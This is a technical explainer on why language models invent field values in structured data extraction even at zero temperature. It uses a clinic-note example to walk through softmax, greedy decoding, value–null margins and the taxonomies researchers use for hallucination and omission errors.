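# Why language models invent values in structured extraction even at zero temperature

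## How a language model fills in a form, and what zero temperature does

Structured extraction is the task of filling a fixed set of named fields with values from a source document. Large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, now do much of this work. In an example from *Structured data generation and extraction*, a page of University of Maryland course notes, a model extracts seven fields for each disaster declaration request in the daily briefing of FEMA, the US disaster agency, including the state, the type of incident and the date of the request. The notes describe models as very good at such tasks but also call spot-checking crucial.

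A spot check can reveal that a model filled in a field, often with a plausible value, when the document contained nothing for it. Developers commonly try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each piece of output. Models still invent values at zero temperature, partly because of how they write out a form.

### A note with no admission date

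Suppose a clinic note reads, in full:

> Seen in clinic 14 March 2025. Blood pressure still high. Started amlodipine 5 mg once daily. Review in six weeks.

The hospital wants three items from every such note: the date of the visit, the drug, and the date of admission to hospital. This patient came to an outpatient clinic, and the note contains no admission date. A correct record looks like this:

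```json
{"visit_date": "2025-03-14", "drug": "amlodipine", "admission_date": null}
```

Null is the explicit output value meaning that the source gives no value for the field. Here is a record with an invented admission date:

```json
{"visit_date": "2025-03-14", "drug": "amlodipine", "admission_date": "2025-03-10"}
```

Nothing in the note supports 10 March, but the date has the right format, falls a few days before the visit, and appears beside two correct values. A clerk who saw only the record could not tell the invented date from the real one.

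Both records are in JSON, a text format that applications widely use to exchange data, in which each field has a name and a value. A schema is the formal description of such an output: its fields, their types, and which of them are required. For the clinic note it might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "visit_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "drug": {"type": "string"},
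    "admission_date": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"}
  },
  "required": ["visit_date", "drug", "admission_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A required field has to appear in the record, but it can hold null if it is also nullable. The admission date above is both, so the record has to include the field but can set it to null. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a feature that makes a model's output follow a schema. The feature accepts only schemas in which every field is required, so developers normally imitate an optional field by adding null to its allowed types. A schema can also restrict a field to an enum, a closed list of allowed values. In one of OpenAI's examples, the unit in a weather record has to be "F" or "C".

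### From scores to text

A model writes the record as text, from left to right, one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol (Karbasi, 2026, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*). According to Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values*, a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. At each step the model processes the instructions, the note and the part of the record already written, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks one token and appends it. This loop repeats until the model produces a stop token or reaches a maximum length (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

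For the clinic note, the important step comes just after the model writes `"admission_date":`. Suppose it has only three candidates for what comes next and, for simplicity, that each is a single token: `"2025`, which opens a date; `null`; and `"unknown`. Let their logits be 2, 1 and 0. These numbers are made up, but the date could plausibly have the highest logit. The University of Maryland's *Correct and consistent extraction*, from the same course, warns that models doing extraction are generally reluctant to answer "I don't know".

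The formula is called softmax, and with temperature it reads

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the resulting probability. The sum runs over all the candidates, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three tokens it gives:

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
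| `"2025` | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% | 100% |
| `null` | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% | 0% |
| `"unknown` | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | under 0.001% | 0% |

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the random draw to throwing a dart at a line segment. The segment is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the piece the dart hits determines the next token. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces. At T = 1, they match the model's original probabilities. At T = 0.5, every logit doubles, so the gap between the date and null grows from 1 to 2 and the date's piece takes up most of the line.

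*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that applying a temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling so that the total is one. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities, so 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.443, 0.060 and 0.008. Dividing these by their sum gives the T = 0.5 column of the table. The most likely candidate gains because squaring shrinks small numbers proportionally more than large ones. The odds of the date against null are exp(1/T), or about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature does not change the order of the candidates.

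At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula breaks down because it would divide by zero. But as T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. (An exact tie would need a separate rule.) So software skips the division and the random draw and takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. *Transforming Decoder-Only Transformers for Accurate WiFi-Telemetry Based Indoor Localization* (2025), which uses a language model to work out positions from WiFi signals, sets temperature to 0.0 and turns sampling off with a separate switch. Google Cloud likewise defines temperature 0 as always selecting the most probable token.

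On the clinic note, greedy decoding writes `"2025` and then chooses the month and day the same way, so a record can end up with 10 March. If null had scored 2 and the date 1, greedy decoding would have written null just as consistently.

Greedy decoding also maximizes only the probability of the next token, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out, and the most probable next token may not begin the most probable full text. In the clinic note example, suppose the most likely full date has a 20% chance once `"2025` is written. Its overall probability is then 0.665 × 0.2, or about 13%, while null has 24.5%. Null is more probable than any particular date, but greedy decoding still writes a date because all the 2025 dates share a first token, and their combined probability is higher than null's.

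Many extraction systems add constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the schema. This makes the record fit the schema, but OpenAI warns that the output can still contain mistakes.

### The case for setting temperature to zero

LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building on language models, lists setting the temperature to 0 first in its extraction advice, *Guidelines*. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) calls this part of the conventional wisdom. Anthropic's developer reference suggests temperatures near 0.0 for analytical and multiple-choice work and near 1.0 for creative work.

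Zero temperature makes sense for extraction because a field like the visit date in the clinic note has one right value, 14 March, and variety can only do harm. With sampling, the risk of an error also grows with the length of the form. Suppose a record involves ten choices and the right token has a 90% probability at each. Sampling at T = 1 gets all ten right with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Greedy decoding takes the 90% token every time and gets all ten right. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation for outputs with many parts in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, but they caution that real errors tend to cluster, so the figure is a guide to the risk rather than a precise bound.

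Zero temperature removes a source of error when the correct token is the most probable one. For the admission date, where it isn't, zero temperature removes the chance of a correct answer. Sampling at T = 1 would write the correct value, null, about one time in four, but greedy decoding never does.

Some model makers give different advice or have removed the temperature setting. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics but 1.0 for data cleaning and data analysis, the closest tasks to extraction in its table. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often models make things up, could not set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT models. It left Google's Gemini models at 1.0 because Google warned that lower values could lead to looping or worse performance on Gemini 3. Google has since deprecated the parameter. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore it,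 and later generations are due to return an error if a request includes it. Google recommends Flash-Lite for high-volume document extraction, a task for which developers used to set the temperature to zero. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove the parameter, and OpenRouter, which resells access to models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has also dropped its sampling parameters. Developers can still set the temperature to zero on models they run themselves and on services that keep the setting.

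### Repeatable, probable, supported

The advice is doubtful when people expect zero temperature to restrict a model to what its source contains. *XGRAG* (2026), a method for explaining answers that a model bases on a graph of linked facts, sets the temperature to 0 to get "more deterministic and factual outputs based strictly on the provided context". It also reports that a low temperature made its explanations more accurate. But the evaluation covered only questions that had an answer, with no case like the missing admission date, so the gain isn't evidence about fields whose values are absent from the source. The quoted phrase also groups together repeatability, probability under the model, and support from the source, although an output can have some of these without the others.

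An output is repeatable if the same input produces it on every run. Zero temperature delivers most of this, though Google Cloud promises only "mostly deterministic" responses and Anthropic warns that results at 0.0 still vary somewhat. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, also makes output repeatable. In an example from the University of Maryland notes, a model with seed 0 should suggest the same five funny names for a terrapin each time. Repeatable output can still be improbable. On the clinic note at T = 1, an unlucky seed could produce `"unknown` on every run, although the model gives that token only a 9% chance. If a hospital runs the note a hundred times and gets 10 March every time, it has learned how the model behaves but still has no evidence about the patient.

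The probability a model gives an output depends on its training and everything in the prompt. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without looking ahead, as already described, but it cannot improve the probabilities themselves. As Karbasi puts it, temperature "does not change what the model knows"; it changes how widely the decoding explores a distribution the model has already produced. The softmax formula's only inputs are the logits and T. The clinic note influences the logits, but the model computes those before temperature is applied, and nothing in the formula compares a candidate token with the note.

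Checking whether the document supports a value requires reading the note. At any temperature, the note supports the visit date of 14 March but not the admission date of 10 March. The admission date would be unsupported even if the patient had gone into hospital that day, because nothing in the note indicates it. Null is the right answer for that field, even though its first token ranks second. Freeman and colleagues, who work on AI-written procedures for industrial equipment, accept that a lower temperature can reduce variation between runs but decline to treat it as a way of reducing hallucination. They are referring to gaps and errors in what a model learned in training, but dividing the logits by a smaller number doesn't supply information missing from the clinic note either.

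## What counts as a fabricated value, and how it differs from other extraction errors

A fabricated value is an output value that the source does not support, even if the value is true. The admission date of 10 March in the clinic note example is fabricated by this definition.

Models make other extraction mistakes besides inventing values, and people often call all of them hallucinations. The differences matter because a check that catches an invented date can accept a real date that the model copied into the wrong field.

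### Comparing the record with the source

For any field, the source either contains a value or doesn't, and the model can return a value, return null, or omit the field.

| | Matching value | Different value | Null | Field missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source gives a value | Correct | Wrong value | Omission | Omission, and a structural error if the schema requires the field |
| Source gives no value | Not possible | Fabrication | Correct null | Structural error if the schema requires the field |

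The visit date belongs in the first row. An output of 14 March is correct, 19 March is a wrong value, and null is an omission. The admission date belongs in the second row because it is an absent field, meaning the source contains no value for it. Null is correct there, and any date is a fabrication.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for turning PDFs into JSON records, is the source of the table's distinction between present, null and missing. It compares each record with gold labels, which are reference answers prepared by human annotators. A value where the gold label is null counts as a hallucination, and a missing field where the gold label has a value counts as an omission. The other two classes are structural errors, such as invalid JSON, and accuracy errors, where the model extracts a value incorrectly.

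*ExtractBench* by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, scores a missing field as if it were null. That is reasonable when only the values matter, but it hides an ambiguity. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset that a model extracted from articles on a metal-coating process, points out that a field may be missing because the article never discussed the attribute or because the model failed to capture it. Context sometimes showed which was the case. If the model had recorded that an optional step did not take place, *HUGO-CS* treated the missing settings for that step as empty.

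### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Output is faithful if it agrees with the source and factual if it agrees with the world. Research on automatic summaries needed both terms because summarizers add true statements as well as false ones. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that 26.9% of one system's summaries were faithful and that another 7.8% were unfaithful but factual. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) defines a hallucination as content that a reader cannot directly infer from the source. It found that much of this content was true, and argues that it can give a summary useful background.

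Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as tests that return 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. For an answer $a$ and a reference $R$,

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c \text{, or is specific and untrue}$$

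Here $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts the claim. If $R$ is the clinic note, it doesn't give enough evidence for an admission date of 10 March, even if that date is true. If the date is true, the note doesn't contradict it either.

An extracted value can be faithful to the document but factually wrong if the document contains a mistake. If the doctor typed 14 March but saw the patient on the 13th, 14 March is still the right value to extract.

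The choice of test can change most of the judgments about which answers are hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues collected 300 answers to general questions from a small model, Mistral-7B, and human annotators judged 147 of them factually correct. GPT-5.4 labeled 144 of those 147 as hallucinations when prompted to judge faithfulness to a short reference answer, but only 40 when prompted to judge factual correctness. Faithfulness was the wrong standard for those questions because a correct answer can contain more than the reference. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for tasks grounded in supplied evidence.

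Someone who reads an admission date in an extracted record will assume that the source note documents an admission. If a hospital uses the records to count how many notes document an admission, a date that is true but did not come from the note makes the count wrong. An auditor who goes back to the note will find no admission date there and cannot tell whether the model guessed correctly.

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), any definition of hallucination must specify the reference world, which parts of it the model receives, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For the clinic note, the reference world is the note, the model receives the text that the software passes to it, and the note takes precedence over anything the model learned in training.

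### Borderline cases

Suppose the model enters 14 March, the visit date, as the admission date. This is a misplaced value: it occurs in the source but belongs to another field, entity or date. It also falls in the fabrication cell of the table, because the note gives no admission date and the model should have returned null. Ferguson and colleagues' rule would class it as a hallucination. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), which covers the extraction of band gaps (an electronic property of materials), would not, because it reserves that word for materials or values absent from the source paper. It has a separate class for values that are in the source paper but aren't band gaps. Both are defensible ways to classify the error, the first by what the field should have contained and the second by where the value came from. But anyone who tests only whether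 the date occurs in the note will miss this error.

A true fact that the note doesn't state is easier to classify. If the form had a field for the drug's brand and the model wrote Norvasc, a real brand of amlodipine, the value would be fabricated because the note names no brand. *Ghost Entities*, a test of three models on eight documents by the company Scidonia, reports many cases like this. GPT-5.4 extracted 231 relationships from a Wikipedia article about language models, and Scidonia counted 169 of them as unsupported. Many correctly linked authors to their papers, but the phrase that the model cited as evidence contained only the paper's title. Scidonia required the support to be in the cited phrase, which is stricter than accepting it from anywhere in the document. It also marked down another model for extracting South Park with the wrong citation, although the article does mention South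 Park. The 169 may therefore include relationships that the article supports elsewhere, in which case annotators who accept evidence from anywhere in the document would report a lower figure.

A calculated value can be correct even if it doesn't appear in the source. Suppose another note prescribes 500 mg of metformin in the morning and 1,000 mg in the evening, and the form asks for the total daily dose. The answer, 1,500 mg, follows from the note by addition. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts clinical information as hallucinated if the reference text neither contains nor entails it, so 1,500 mg would not count. An annotator who wants only values copied from the page would prefer null.

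The parts also have to be complete. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), a review of tools for extracting data from clinical studies, describes a recurring difficulty in which a trial's total number of participants may have to be calculated by adding up its groups. Such implied numbers can lead to inflated counts. In the clinic note, the date calculated from "Review in six weeks" is also doubtful. Counting 42 days from the visit gives 25 April, but the doctor may have meant roughly six weeks, and the clinic may have booked another day.

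Reformatting is usually harmless. If the note has "14 March 2025" and the record has "2025-03-14", the value is correct because both name the same day. Zhang and colleagues convert dates to a standard format before comparing them. Reformatting becomes a problem when it adds or removes information. The date 03/04/2025 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and converting it to the standard format requires choosing one. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* counts the loss of the "~" from "~1.45 eV" as an error, since the record then presents an approximate figure as exact.

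Suppose the hospital scans a paper note, the text-recognition software turns 14 March into 19 March, and the model copies that date. The record doesn't match the paper, but it is faithful to the text the model received. The error comes from the scan, and *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) points out that a stronger language model cannot recover information lost at that stage. Models that read the image directly also misread values. In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, a benchmark of forms, receipts and similar documents, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) show one that read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32. They class this as a failure of perception, separate from hallucination. But their automatic faithfulness test looks for each value in a corrected transcript of the document, so it would reject both misread and invented numbers.

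Damaged text leaves more room for disagreement about what counts as fabricated. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) assigns null to fields that are absent or unrecognizable, but also counts a language model's ability to infer fields from corrupted text as an advantage. A model can safely restore the missing letter in "Ma_ch", but it would be guessing the second digit of "1_ March" unless something else in the document determines it.

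If the model gives the visit date as 2 February, and nothing in the note resembles that date, the error falls under "wrong value" in the table because the note does give a visit date. The value is also fabricated, since it has no basis in the source. It fits Ferguson and colleagues' general description of hallucination as a value absent from the source, but they score a value as hallucinated only when the gold label is null. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* likewise measures fabrication only with questions about entities that don't exist and optional fields that a document lacks. These restrictions leave out some inventions, but they avoid having to guess whether 2 February was invented or very badly misread.

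The gold label can also be wrong. Suppose a second page of the note records an admission on 10 March and the annotator overlooked it. A model that found the date would get a fabrication on its score, although its answer is correct. Such cases are common enough to change results:

- In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), judges estimated that the documents supported 20.5% of the facts from a Qwen model that the benchmark had marked wrong, and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1. Accepting these would raise the share of extracted facts that are correct from 0.421 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.307 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1.
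- *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) checked 104 apparent false positives in biomedical labeling by hand and found that 17.3% were missing gold labels.
- *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found a substantial amount of wrong or inconsistent reference data in every public benchmark it reviewed.

Annotators also invent values. Schmidt and colleagues describe a dataset whose annotators inferred information that wasn't in the text, which made the gold labels less consistent. If an annotator had guessed 10 March for the clinic note, a model that correctly returned null would lose a point for an omission.

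### When the instructions allow inference

Some tasks ask for more than the document states. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* describes a 2008 competition in which systems had to decide from hospital records whether each patient had obesity and 15 related diseases. The "textual" task called for explicit evidence, so "unmentioned" could be the correct label for a disease that the record never named. The "intuitive" task called for a prediction where the evidence was not explicit, so the organizers removed that label. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* describes the intuitive labels as medical experts' reading of the same records.

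A doctor would likewise infer a diagnosis of hypertension from the clinic note, which mentions high blood pressure and a new prescription for amlodipine. The model should return null if the form asks for the diagnosis as written, but hypertension if it asks for the likely diagnosis. If the instructions allow general medical knowledge, the model can also record that amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker, because that is true of all amlodipine. It still can't record the brand name Norvasc, because medical knowledge doesn't establish which brand this patient received. The model can't infer an admission date from this note, whatever the instructions allow.

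Models can also infer too much. Of the 104 apparent false positives sampled, *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* attributed 26.9% to "inferential overreach" and 29.8% to over-generalizing from context. The models tended to turn partial cues into broader claims than the passage supported.

A developer can settle many of these disputes in the field's description. When extraction systems disagreed and more than one reading was defensible, Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the schema and added format requirements, location hints and warnings about similar fields to the description. For the clinic note, the description could be "date of admission as written in the note; do not use the visit date; null if none".

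### What researchers call a hallucination

Papers use the word "hallucination" for different sets of errors. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the most common definition is output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, which includes garbled text as well as invented facts. Some of the work it covers counts only unsupported content. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, treats hallucination as one kind of error, in which a model generates an unsupported real-world fact.

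Medical papers often use "hallucination" more broadly. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% on reports of operations to remove blood clots. Nearly 45% of those hallucinations gave the wrong side for a blood vessel, and another described a successful operation as unsuccessful. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of models for detecting hallucinations, also counts omissions when the task requires a complete account, but counts unsupported information only when the task requires strict adherence to the context.

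The number of hallucinations reported depends heavily on which errors count as hallucinations. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* sorted 79 errors that ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, made with one prompt while extracting background data for systematic reviews. It found 46 missing values, 21 incorrect values, 2 fabricated values and 10 other errors. A researcher who counts only fabrications would report 2 hallucinations. Adding incorrect values would bring the total to 23, and adding missing values as well would bring it to 69. These figures are shares of errors rather than of fields, so they can't be used to calculate how often the model fills in a field that should be empty.

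### Different risks and different remedies

Ferguson and colleagues note that a hallucination can introduce false information into later systems, while an omission loses true information. A clerk who sees null for a date can go back to the note, but an invented date gives the clerk no reason to check. Null isn't always the safer mistake, though. If a note records a penicillin allergy and the extracted record has null, a doctor may assume the patient has no allergies.

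Figures from clinical writing suggest that omissions are more common than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that, of 12,999 sentences evaluated, 1.47% contained hallucinations and 3.45% contained omissions. The evaluators thought that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that 5 of 6 fabrications at a Japanese hospital were rated major, compared with 5 of 12 context errors. These are too few cases to establish a difference, and both sources concern written notes or summaries, not forms with fixed fields.

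Repeating the extraction can recover values the model omitted. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, a general repeat of the extraction, part of 300 further model calls on 50 documents, added 54 correct facts. If the field is absent from the document, a repeat only gives the model another chance to invent a value. The remedy is to let the model return null and to check any value it does return against the source. Misread digits need a better scan or better text recognition, and misplaced values need a clearer field description. Searching the document for the value won't catch a misplaced one, such as the visit date in the admission field, because the value does appear in the document.

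Setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough to prevent any of these errors. Ji and colleagues used that setting for every model they tested and still found misread digits, an address taken from the wrong line, a net total in the field for the gross amount, and an address that appeared nowhere in the image. They didn't test other temperatures, so their results can't show whether the setting made any of these errors rarer.

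## Why the most probable output can be an unsupported one

At zero temperature, some invented values disappear and others appear on every run. In the simplest case, the difference between two logits determines which happens to a given field.

### The value–null margin

Take an absent field, such as the admission date in the clinic note, and suppose the model has only two ways to continue after the field's name. It can write a token that begins a value, with logit $z_v$, or the token that begins null, with logit $z_n$. The softmax formula then gives

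$$P(\text{value}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\exp(z_v/T)+\exp(z_n/T)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-D/T)}, \qquad D = z_v - z_n$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(z_v/T)$. The difference $D$ is the value–null margin. The formula depends on the logits only through $D$ because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out. In the earlier table for the clinic note, the date had a logit of 2 and null had 1, so the margin was 1.

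The value is more likely than null when the margin D is positive, and less likely when D is negative. Temperature divides D by a positive number, which can change the margin's size but not its sign. As T approaches 0, D/T goes to positive or negative infinity, and the chance of a value goes to 100% or 0%. At T = 0, the output depends only on the sign of D, so a margin of 0.01 produces a value just as reliably as a margin of 10.

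| Margin D | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| −0.4 | 40% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

At T = 1 the model is close to undecided in both rows, but greedy decoding gives the same answer every time.

Whether greedy decoding reduces fabrications across a batch of documents depends on the mix of margins. Suppose that of 100 absent fields, 30 have a margin of 0.4 and 70 have a margin of −0.4. At T = 1 the expected number of fabrications is 30 × 0.60 + 70 × 0.40, or about 46. At T = 0 it is 30. Greedy decoding removes the 28 fabrications expected from sampling where null is more probable, and adds 12 where null is less probable but sampling would sometimes have chosen it. If 60 fields have a margin of 0.4 and 40 have −0.4, greedy decoding removes 16 fabrications and adds 24, so the total rises from about 52 to 60.

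Switching from sampling to greedy decoding can increase fabrications even if null is more probable in most fields. Suppose the margin in favor of an invented value is 0.1 in 40 fields and −3 in the other 60. Sampling at T = 1 produces about 21 invented values in the first group and 3 in the second, 24 in all, while greedy decoding produces 40. Greedy decoding removes the 3 errors in the second group but adds about 19 in the first. The margins depend on training and on the prompt, and a developer who doesn't know them has to measure whether fabrications rise or fall.

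When a document doesn't give a field's value, sampling can fabricate one even if the model scores null higher. Greedy decoding removes those fabrications, but it fabricates a value on every run if a value's first token scores higher than null. Similarly, if the document does give the value but null scores higher, greedy decoding omits the value on every run.

### Values made of several tokens

Most values take several tokens to write, and the probability of the first token is the sum of the probabilities of every value that begins with it. The 2025 dates in the clinic note example had this advantage over null. The advantage can be even larger in text fields, since every string in JSON begins with a quotation mark.

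Suppose the opening quotation mark is its own token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.70 and null 0.30. The most likely string after the quotation mark has a probability of 0.10, so its overall probability is 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.07. Greedy decoding picks the quotation mark because 0.70 is higher than 0.30, and then has to finish a string. The resulting output has a probability of 0.07, though null was more than four times as probable.

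These numbers are only an illustration, and real tokenizers divide text differently. Some join the quotation mark to the space before it or the letters after it, which changes the first token's probability.

A number field can behave in the opposite way, because numbers have no shared opening mark. Suppose null again has probability 0.30, and seven different digits each have probability 0.10 as the first token of a number. The total probability of writing a value is again 0.70, but greedy decoding now writes null, because no single digit is more probable. Sampling at T = 1 would invent a number 70% of the time. So two fields can have the same total probability of a value and get opposite outputs at zero temperature, because the format gives the possible values a shared first token in one field but not in the other.

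The number field also shows a limit of the two-option formula. The margin compares null with only the most probable value token, which is enough to determine the greedy choice. For the digits, the margin is ln(0.10/0.30), or about −1.1, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a value at T = 1. The true chance is 70%, which includes the other six digits that the formula leaves out.

### Searching for the most probable whole output

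In the quotation-mark example, software that compared complete outputs would choose null, with probability 0.30, over the most probable string, with probability 0.07. Greedy decoding can't make that comparison because it compares only candidates for the next token.

Beam search looks further ahead by keeping several partial outputs, extending each of them, and retaining the most probable. If it kept two, it would keep both null and the quotation mark, and it would return null because the best string has a probability of only 0.07. But it still examines only a few of the possible outputs. The version that Zenn and Geiping (2026) used in *When are likely answers right?* also adjusts scores for length, which can favor a long string over a short null.

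Lowering the temperature can make the model less likely to produce its most probable complete output. Suppose the first token is either null, with probability 0.30, or a quotation mark, with probability 0.70, and the quotation mark leads to ten equally likely strings, each with an overall probability of 0.07. Setting T = 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them, so null falls from 30% to about 16%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the eleven complete outputs instead would raise null to about 65%.

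Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at low temperature differs from sampling from their alternative, the power distribution, and call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the possible continuations of a token, then raises the sum to a power. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to that power before adding, so it favors a token that leads to one likely output over a token that leads to many unlikely ones. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give a two-token example in which one of the possible first tokens has uncertain continuations. Answers that begin with that token get 0.213 of the probability under the power distribution with a power of 2, and 0.308 at the corresponding temperature of 1/2.

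A better search would not always solve the problem. It works in the quotation-mark example only because no single string is more probable than null. Suppose instead that the model gives a 40% chance to entering 14 March, the visit date, as the admission date, and 30% to null. The most probable complete output is now the misplaced date, so even an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output, would return it. A high probability means "typical, not correct", as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* puts it.

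Exact search can also cause omissions. Null is always the same output, while a correct value may have several wordings that split its probability. Suppose a note records high blood pressure, and the model gives 0.25 to "high blood pressure", 0.25 to "hypertension", 0.20 to "raised blood pressure" and 0.30 to null. The correct answers total 0.70, but an exact search returns null. Greedy decoding returns a correct answer here if the three strings share an opening quotation mark. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in the title of *Surface Form Competition*, using "computer" and "PC" as their example.

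Research on machine translation had already found that the most probable output could be a poor choice. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. For sentences like those in the training data, the samples covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the languages. The single most likely translation had so little of the probability that they considered it "essentially arbitrary". Earlier work had found that the most likely translation was empty in many cases.

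Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same thing in LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. An exact search returned an empty answer for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rates were 16% and 7.7% for two versions of the model trained further on instructions and conversations. They argue that this happens because an open question has many good answers, each with a tiny probability, but only one empty answer. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. By that reasoning, an exact search should wrongly return null less often for a visit date than for a free-text summary.

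Those models are old. In newer work, Zenn and Geiping tested more directly whether probable answers are correct, comparing eight decoding methods on small open models and six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, a more probable answer was often more likely to be right. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it was positive. Choosing between null and a date is a choice between answers to the same prompt, so the near-zero correlation is the more relevant result for extraction. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the six benchmarks tests absent fields.

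Favoring probable whole outputs has produced large gains in mathematics. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models to do this in a single pass and raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23.0 percentage points over the untrained model at the same temperature. They point out that a correct answer can be more probable than any one wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined, as null is in the quotation-mark example. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also trained models toward the power distribution, but saw gains beyond low-temperature decoding only when the original model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

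When a field is absent from the document, the most probable output is correct if null is more probable than any single invented value. That is plausible when the model spreads probability across many possible values. It is less plausible when the document contains one value that looks like it fits, such as the visit date in the clinic note.

### How one invented value leads to another

A record usually has several fields, and the model writes each one with the earlier ones in front of it. For fields $f_1$ to $f_n$ and a document $d$, the probability of the whole record is

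$$P(f_1,\dots,f_n \mid d) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(f_k \mid d, f_1,\dots,f_{k-1})$$

Each factor depends on the earlier fields, even those the document doesn't support, so what the model has already written can change the margin for later fields.

Suppose the hospital adds a discharge date to its form, directly after the admission date. If the model has written null for the admission, a discharge date would make little sense, and its margin might be −2. If the model has written 10 March, a discharge date would complete the pair, and its margin might be 1. Under greedy decoding, the model invents both dates if the admission margin is 0.4 and neither if it is −0.4, so a small change in one margin can add two fabricated values. Sampling at T = 1 is less consistent. With an admission margin of 0.4, the model invents both dates about 44% of the time and neither about 35% of the time.

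The second invented value can make the first look more credible. A discharge on 13 March would fit between the admission on the 10th and the clinic visit on the 14th, so software that checks only the order of the dates would accept all three.

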